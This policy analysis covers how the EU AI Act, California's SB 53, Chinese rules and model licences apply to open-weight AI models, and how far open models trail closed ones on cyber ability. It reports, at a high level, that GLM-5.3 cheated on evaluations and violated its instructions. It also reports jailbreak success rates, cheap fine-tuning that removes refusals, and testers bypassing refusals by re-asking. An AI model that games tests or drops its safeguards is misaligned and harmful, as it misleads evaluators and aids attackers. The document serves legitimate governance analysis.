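|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, total known | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.2 trillion |
| Model with 42 billion active weights and systemic risk, total unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 13 trillion |
| Same size without systemic risk, total unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 130 billion |

These substitute limits are usually lower than the real ones. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier who knew this could use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. A modifier who could not find out the figure would reach the limit with about one-ninetieth of that compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for the companies that build on its model.

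The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion at that time, but that more could later. Cursor's Composer 2 probably does. Cursor says it did about three-quarters of the computation for the model, which is three times what Kimi K2.5 took and nine times the limit. If Cursor supplies Composer 2 in the EU and the model counts as general-purpose, Cursor is its provider, and Moonshot AI is responsible only for Kimi K2.5.

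### What the modifier then owes

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The open-source exemption can remove some of these duties if the modifier publishes the modified model under a suitable licence.

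The burden is much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the altered model has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties in Article 55. This requires a full safety programme rather than a short supplement to someone else's documentation.

A company that keeps its altered model private may still have these duties. Under the guidelines, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service the company sells or affects the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that heavily retrained an open model to assess claims could become a provider without publishing the result.

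California's SB 53 has no one-third rule. It adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so even a person who lightly fine-tunes a published model trained with more than 10^26 operations could arguably count as having trained a frontier model. That reading would be harsh, and the state could fine only large developers, but the law could be clearer.

### Why removing safeguards falls below the limit

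Removing a model's refusals takes very little training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 1,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute that would make the person doing it a provider. Editing the weights directly may take no training. The person can post the modified model for anyone to download and owe the Commission no tests, documentation or incident reports. A company that trained the same model on six trillion tokens of Portuguese text would owe documentation and probably safety tests, even if the training made the model no more dangerous.

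Small changes can also add up. If five companies in turn each add a tenth of the original computation, none of them crosses the limit, though together they add half. Such chains are fairly common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, found that 7 per cent of downloads were of models that people had altered at least twice.

The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original computation to change the model noticeably and involve a lot of data, so regulators and other companies may need to know about it. The limit is relative because the same training data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more strictly. Another reason for the rule is that many European businesses adapt existing models, and a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that those making small changes "should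 not be unduly burdened".

Most importantly, the Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess that risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, including cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice follows the same logic in requiring safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning.

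That is a sensible division of work for models with systemic risk, because someone has to test, before release, for alterations that take little computation. But developers of less capable models have no duty to run such tests. The division also doesn't address modifiers who deliberately remove safeguards and publish the result. The obvious objection is that computation measures how much work someone did rather than how much danger they added.

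Lowering the limit would be a poor solution because hobbyists and small firms would have to document harmless changes, while people planning attacks would ignore the rule. A law against knowingly publishing a dangerous model with its safeguards removed would be better targeted, but it would need exceptions for safety researchers and would still miss anonymous uploaders.

The existing rule might be flexible enough to cover some of these cases. The one-third limit is only an indication, and the underlying test includes whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk. The European Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model does so, however little computation it took. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third limit. A modifier would have good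 reason to rely on that sentence, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

### Companies that build and use products

A company that builds downloaded weights into a product is normally the provider of the resulting AI system, even if it never changes the weights. Its duties, and those of the deployers who use the product, depend mainly on the system's purpose.

Some uses have been illegal for everyone since February 2025, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026, chatbot providers must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marking duty suits open-weight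 models fairly well, because the company running the model can add a watermark as it generates text and does not need one that survives in the weights. Publishing the product as open source does not remove these duties.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

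Suppose a recruitment firm downloads Kimi K2.5 and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Once the postponed rules apply, the firm must manage the tool's risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the tool complies before selling it. An employer that uses the tool must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about the tool. Training the model does not by itself make Moonshot AI responsible for the tool.

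Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or turns another system to a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general chatbot to decide which applicants to reject. The chatbot's original provider must then supply information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

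Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The requirement makes little sense for someone who downloads a file and never speaks to the developer. If the model qualifies for a separate open-source exemption, the developer also doesn't have to provide the usual documentation to companies building on it. The recruitment firm may therefore have to explain a component it knows very little about.

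Voluntary documentation often does not fill that gap. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites a review of 100 model cards, the pages that describe models on Hugging Face. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information about safety and about how the models reach their answers.

Mojica-Hanke and her colleagues searched more than 4 million of these cards and similar pages, about a million discussions and 73 million records of changes on Hugging Face, and found just over 1,500 genuine references to the AI Act in English. Many cards claimed compliance or assigned responsibility to downstream users, but they focused on who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied. Such a statement cannot transfer a developer's own legal duties, though it may still be useful under Article 25 if it clearly rules out high-risk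 uses. The researchers searched only for explicit mentions, so they would have missed developers who followed the rules without naming the Act.

Even before the postponed rules apply, the recruitment firm and its customers must follow existing law on discrimination and data protection. The same is broadly true of American companies, which can break employment, consumer protection or privacy law whether they use an open-weight model or a hosted one.

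### Platforms that store weights and companies that run them

A platform such as Hugging Face is not the provider of the models its users upload. Its main European duties come from the Digital Services Act. A platform can avoid liability for illegal material it does not know about, but must act quickly once it knows. It must also let people report illegal content and give reasons when it removes something. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything it stores. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property.

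These rules work best when the material itself is clearly illegal. A platform would have strong grounds to immediately remove a model trained to produce sexual images of children. A general model without refusals is harder to classify, because usually no law prohibits publishing one, and a complaint that it might help a hacker does not prove that the file is illegal.

Platforms can also remove models under their own rules. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) records that Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Uploaders can "gate" a model, requiring people to accept conditions or request access before downloading it. Users seldom raise the AI Act with uploaders. In the study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, a search for the Act matched only 73 of about a million discussion threads. Some of those matches were false, but some of the genuine ones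 reported alleged violations.

Companies that run models for customers have much more control. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven of these companies offered it on the first day, including Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI. Each has the same controls over its own service as a closed developer has. But a service that runs the weights unchanged does not become the model's provider, because someone else has already placed the model on the market. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifically requires such a service to keep the original developer's filters.

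This gap matters because few people own machines that can run the largest open-weight models. If the main hosting services checked customers and blocked dangerous requests, misuse would be harder for people without their own hardware. An attacker could still rent bare computing power and run the model privately, or choose a less careful service. The original developer could require safeguards in its contracts with these companies, but a permissive licence gives it little leverage over a company that just downloads the model.

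### A private person at home

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs a model at home to write stories or organise photographs does not have to register it, test it or keep logs. A freelance designer who uses the same model for a client is a deployer, but would have few duties unless the work involved, for example, a deepfake or a high-risk system.

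Ordinary law still applies to what people do with a model, so fraud, hacking, harassment and making sexual images of children remain crimes when done with AI. But these laws are mostly enforced after somebody has acted and the police have found out, whereas a hosted service can sometimes block the request. Hobbyists who modify a model and share it for free are unlikely to count as providers, because their changes are usually small and they do not supply the model commercially.

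### What licences add

A licence sets the developer's conditions for using the weights. Normally only the rights holder can enforce it, and it can prohibit things that are otherwise legal. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face, but most widely used models have one of a few permissive licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 307 of the top 500 models had permissive licences, and 223 of those used Apache 2.0.

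The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow commercial use and alteration for almost any purpose, but people who redistribute the model must keep the licence notice. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, deleted the original MIT licence file before launching a model built on DeepSeek V3 in March 2026, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*. Moonshot AI's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 added one condition, which Willison describes as an attribution requirement for large commercial users. It applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

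Meta released the small Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports, but chose its own restrictive Muse Model License for the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta's announcement did not include the threshold at which a company must pay or ask permission. A business has to check that threshold before it builds a product on the model, because replacing the model later could be expensive.

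Meta's older licences show how such limits can work. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* required people who distributed copies to include a notice, and made Meta's acceptable use policy part of the agreement. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Because Meta counted users on the date it released the model, this clause applied to its biggest existing rivals but not to a start-up that grew large later. The Llama 2 licence went further in some respects. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, users lost the licence if they used the model to improve other models or brought a copyright claim against Meta over Llama.

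Meta's use policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 also gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights in the multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. The policies exempted people using a finished product that contained such a model. A company in Paris therefore could not lawfully build on Llama 4, but a competitor in New York could, and could sell the product in Paris. The restriction probably did not free Meta from a provider's duties under the AI Act, because the exception let products built on the models into the EU market.

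### Do use restrictions work?

Many developers use licences to prohibit activities such as harassment or surveillance. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) examined 1.7 million model pages on Hugging Face. Fewer than 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1 per cent of models used one that restricted behaviour. Such restrictions seem to be becoming more common when models are weighted by downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences with acceptable use policies were replacing unrestricted ones.

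Some developers doubt that these restrictions help. The Japanese project LLM-jp chose Apache 2.0 for its latest models, and its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore the licence, while responsible users may face substantial constraints. This is a strong argument against relying on a licence to stop criminals. Restrictions may work better on established companies, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. Restrictions also give a host a clear reason to remove a customer who breaks them.

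A restriction also has to reach the people who use later versions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of it. Yet *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that half of the models derived directly from Gemma had lost their licence label. It also found derivatives of restricted models that carried Apache or MIT labels, which wrongly suggest that almost any use is allowed.

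The losses appear even greater when developers put models into software. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from training data through models on Hugging Face to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Permissive licences survived the whole chain in 95.1 per cent of cases, but no category of licence that carried obligations did so in more than 7 per cent. Licences written specifically for machine learning, which often restrict use, survived only 4.2 per cent of steps from model to application.

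An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, covered 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. It found that 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application dropped restrictive clauses in favour of permissive terms. This share is not directly comparable with the 4.2 per cent figure, which is a survival rate for one group of licences.

Both results probably overstate how often developers break the rules. A programmer can put an MIT licence on an application's code without claiming that the licence covers the model the application uses. The original restrictions may also appear in a file that an automated search misses. Even so, the person who installs the application may see only the MIT label and never learn that the model's developer prohibited a particular use.

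A missing label does not cancel the original licence. Nobody can grant rights they do not have, so a company that relies on a false MIT label may still be infringing. To enforce the licence, the developer has to discover the breach and identify the user. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the developer would mainly have to rely on a contract, and someone who got an unlabelled copy from a stranger may never have agreed to one.

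*Don't Trust the Label* recommends that rights holders who need compliance use contracts or gated access as well as a licence. Gating at least gives the developer a record of who accepted the terms. But it applies only to the official page, and a person who accepts the terms can post an ungated copy elsewhere.

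## Do duties on some developers matter when similar weights come from elsewhere?

Duties on one group of developers do most to prevent misuse when that group publishes the most capable weights. In December 2026 the most capable open weights came from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models and ahead of every American open-weight model. US rules can therefore do little about what attackers can already download, but they still matter for stronger American models whose weights remain secret. EU law also covers foreign developers but is harder to enforce against a company with no business in Europe. Chinese developers have few binding duties over published weights, and outside testers have found their safeguards weak.

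### How far behind are open weights?

Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open release. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

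By this measure the Chinese and American leaders are 84 days apart, which is how long the closed models took to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's. Amazon might need more or less time to make the same improvement. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, and counting from that day cuts the initial lag from 64 days to 52.

The general gap between open and closed models has not closed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025.

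Open models are further behind in hacking. In October 2026, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The index combines results from many cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

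In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports two kinds of tests that AISI ran itself. The first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from technically minded novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second had each model attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The gaps were about four and seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

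AISI returned to the question in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Moonshot published comparable weights about five months later.

| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
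| General ability, December 2026 | Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Best open models | 4 months |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Harder simulated networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

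### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from timing. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in spring 2026. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its four-to-seven-month estimate whether open models would match those advances. Lee and Barry measured the gap later, when GLM-5.3 was out but Kimi K3.1 Pro was not.

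The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, or the training data may have included the answers. Models can also inflate their own scores by cheating. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations (Pogorelec 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). AISI's results, by contrast, probably understate what open models can do, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

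These figures don't fully measure what an attacker gains from open weights, because evaluators often test closed models with their safeguards off, while attackers usually face them on. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and that the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Even if an independent tester found a smaller difference, the best open model could still be more useful to an attacker than a closed model six months ahead.

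### What China requires

China's main binding rules on generative AI apply to services rather than weights. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot therefore has duties for its Kimi assistant, but uploading the weights seems to add none. A company that downloads the weights and uses them to run a public chatbot in China takes on the duties for that chatbot.

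Liability law could put some pressure on developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. The court's official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as systems become more autonomous. That could help someone injured by a hosted agent, but it leaves open how much care a developer owes for weights that others have altered.

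The newest official guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. TC260 has issued a new version every year since 2024, according to Xinhua's notice of the September launch, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework lists weaknesses in both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders struggle to check them and users cannot adjust them. People can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of an open model, and the developer cannot repair every copy. TC260 also warns that AI is enabling people with little skill to carry out cyberattacks. Its analysis of the risk is thus close to that of Western governments.

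The framework is not law. In a television interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. The interviewer noted that it also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. A Chinese company might find it risky to ignore a yardstick endorsed by its regulator, even though nobody can sue it for doing so.

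Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties. Z.ai helped write the framework in which they cite this advice, but released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which prohibits no uses.

### What Chinese developers do

During its two-week staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released all 320 billion weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. They can keep that requirement for as long as they want, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended permanently on 28 August.

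Two weeks may be enough for defenders to find some flaws with a new model, but it is not enough to change how quickly software companies deliver their fixes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each attack that GLM-5.3 later built from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users.

Moonshot also hosts its models before it publishes the weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the hosted model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.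 On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot still released the weights, under what TechInformed calls a custom licence. The two governments gave a useful public warning four days before the promised release date, but neither had a procedure for asking Moonshot to wait.

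Their other assessments came after the weights were public.

| Model | Weights public | Government assessment published |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July, 31 days later |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July, 4 days before the deadline |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | 17 September, 20 days later |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 8 December, 34 days later |

Willison notes that Moonshot's own launch benchmarks compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Such benchmarks measure what a model can do for customers, but not what attackers could modify it to do.

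DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* rated the model's safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and higher when DeepSeek's risk-control system was also running. People who download the weights can leave that system out. CAISI reported in September 2025 that a later version, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. When AISI tested the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

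The evidence on Z.ai is more mixed. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web. CAISI (2026) found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

These outside tests show that a government can examine foreign weights without the developer's help, but they do not replace the developer's own work before release. CAISI and AISI mostly tested the models as published, while a worst-case fine-tuning test takes more time and is most useful before anyone else has the weights.

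### Ergo and Mistral Large 4

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. The model has 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active at each step. By the 6 × P × D formula, it would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk after about 30 trillion training tokens and California's threshold after about 300 trillion. It could well be above the EU's threshold and is probably below California's. New York's law takes effect a month too late to cover the release, and the White House's voluntary review reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

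Amazon has signed the EU's Code of Practice. If Ergo is above the EU threshold and Amazon offers it in Europe, the company must have completed a full risk assessment before release, but the full report could reach the AI Office as late as 22 December because the Code allows a 15-business-day extension. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), in The Rundown AI, reports the company's coding results, in which Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost. These results do not show how the weights would behave after malicious fine-tuning.

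The French company Mistral AI, another signatory, released the weights of Large 4 in late October. The Next Web described it as a trillion-parameter model. If all those weights are active for each token, it would pass the EU threshold after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. If only a small share are active, as in Kimi, it would need far more. Mistral is based in the EU, so the Commission can supervise it more easily than any other company discussed here.

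Outsiders may learn little about the safety testing of either model. The Code requires companies to send the detailed evidence to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Researchers could therefore be unable to compare a company's results with those for GLM-5.3, even if the company tested its weights thoroughly.

### How far the rules reach abroad

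The AI Act's duties apply to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Moonshot and Mistral therefore have the same duties for similar models, unless Moonshot clearly excludes the EU.

Enforcement is the harder problem. The Commission can fine a foreign developer, but it will struggle to collect if the company has no staff, property or customers in Europe. It has more influence over a company that sells access to European businesses, and over European companies that use the weights. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP may also miss the models that matter most. GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, led the open models in hacking. If only a small part of those weights are active at each step, its training may have used less than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would then have to designate the model individually.

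California's SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies from its definition of a frontier developer. A Chinese company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and made it available in the state could therefore have to publish a transparency report. But the state's attorney general could seek a penalty only if the company counted as a large developer, and even then would have to pursue a company in Beijing for a fairly small amount.

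Federal export controls apply to technology leaving the United States, so they don't cover weights that arrive from China. Under separate rules, the Commerce Department can restrict some technology from foreign adversaries. It used those rules in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. A similar order could stop American companies from using or hosting a Chinese model, but it would not prevent a Chinese developer such as Moonshot from publishing one.

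### Restricting users instead

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed restricting users of Chinese models. Their report recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the companies that use Chinese models, and warns that removing the models later would take years.

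The proposal makes some sense as a way to limit dependence on foreign suppliers. It might also keep a model with a hidden fault out of a power station. But it does nothing about deliberate misuse, because people who would use a model to commit crimes are unlikely to be federal contractors.

Enforcement would be awkward too. A contractor that used Cursor's Composer 2 when it launched had no obvious way to know that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. Licence labels often disappear as developers build on one another's models, so the government would need reliable records of where a model came from. It would also have to decide how much retraining is needed before a Chinese model counts as American.

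### Would stricter rules only move users abroad?

Critics of domestic rules argue that anyone who wants open weights will get them from a country with fewer restrictions. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable systems.

American companies have already moved towards Chinese models, but safety rules can hardly be the reason, because the United States has almost none for open weights. The House chairs' report attributes the shift to the models being cheap, easy to customise and good. The price difference can be large. By AISI's figures, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A costly testing rule might push a few more companies to foreign models, but we can't estimate how many from the existing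 shift.

The argument is stronger for attackers, who can ignore licences, procurement rules and national loyalties. Suppose one developer is about to publish weights with some dangerous ability, and a second developer will publish equally dangerous ones later. If a rule delays only the first developer, then:

time gained = the shorter of (the delay, the gap between the two releases)

GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August and Kimi K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, 68 days later. If a regulator had made Z.ai wait 90 days, attackers would have waited only 68 days longer, provided Kimi is at least as good at hacking. If the rule had also covered Moonshot, they would have waited the full 90. Delaying Ergo by 90 days would have gained nothing if Kimi was already better at everything an attacker might want.

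Critics of these duties apply the idea of marginal risk to weights released abroad. A release that only matches existing weights adds little to what attackers can do, whoever publishes it. The critics are right about developers whose releases don't exceed what is already available, and American open-weight developers are currently in that position.

They are wrong to extend the argument to every American model, because the most capable release sets the level of risk. The best closed models are mostly American and months ahead. If a company published weights as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337, everyone would immediately have a better model than China offers. A duty that prevented or delayed such a release would matter until another developer caught up, which on current measurements would take about three months for general ability and perhaps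 four to seven for hacking.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sees little point in arguing over whether to restrict closed models when open ones are catching up. But a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues say this helped those organisations find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restricted release worked, and finding a flaw does not fix it. Even so, the number is too large to call the delay pointless.

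The benefit is easier to see before a release than afterwards. Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October. More disclosures may mean that attackers have better tools or that defenders are finding old faults faster, and we cannot tell from the count alone how much open weights contributed to either.

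Regulators also need to compare models separately for each danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on general ability, but a less capable American model trained heavily on virology could still be the most dangerous model available to a bioterrorist. To excuse the release, its developer would have to show that the best foreign weights gave as much help with biology after the same fine-tuning, and Kimi's coding scores would not show that.

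The availability of similar weights from abroad is no argument against duties that protect a model's own users. If a hospital uses Ergo and the model gives dangerous advice, the patient is no safer because Kimi exists. Documentation, warnings and corrected versions help the people who chose that model, even if it is well behind the leading one.

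## Should open-weight models face the same tests as closed ones?

Developers should have the same duty to test an open-weight model as a closed model of similar ability, but the tests should differ. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the developer has to find out before publication what the model can do without them. The companies that argued about this in 2026 disagreed about whether the law should require testing and whether a bad result should stop a release, but few opposed testing itself.

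### What the main parties asked for

The dispute became public in July 2026, amid reports that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a large group of companies opposed restrictions in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by early August. The signatories accept that a developer cannot control published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and they favour rigorous evaluation without saying whether it should be compulsory. Microsoft rents out the computers on which many businesses run open-weight models, so it gains when more businesses use such models.

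Google and OpenAI also signed, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning Washington about the risks of powerful open models. OpenAI told Axios that it wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, which is compatible with the letter.

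On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that plan to build and share open security tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance opposes blanket restrictions but supports safeguards, rules against malicious use and rigorous evaluation. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models, and many other members sell hosting or security software.

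*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its reply three days later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if testing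 slowed its open competitors.

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's position on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He objects to "a rigid process and review timeline" for new models. Instead, he wants American labs to give the government checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, and engineers who can help repair critical systems. Officials could then start work before the model was finished, and the public would not have to wait for them. His other requests include:

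- no restrictions on open models, including foreign ones
- legal protection for distillation, and fewer limits on the data American developers can use for training
- tighter control of the physical materials for biological and chemical weapons, and faster approval of new treatments

Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's independent directors would approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release met them. Meta's October announcement of Muse Spark Open did not mention such a review.

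Meta has a commercial reason to favour openness. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* contrasts Meta with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which increasingly make money by controlling access to their best models. Free weights attract developers to Meta and put pressure on those companies' prices. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate licence to deploy Muse Spark Open in its products, so Meta can still charge large users.

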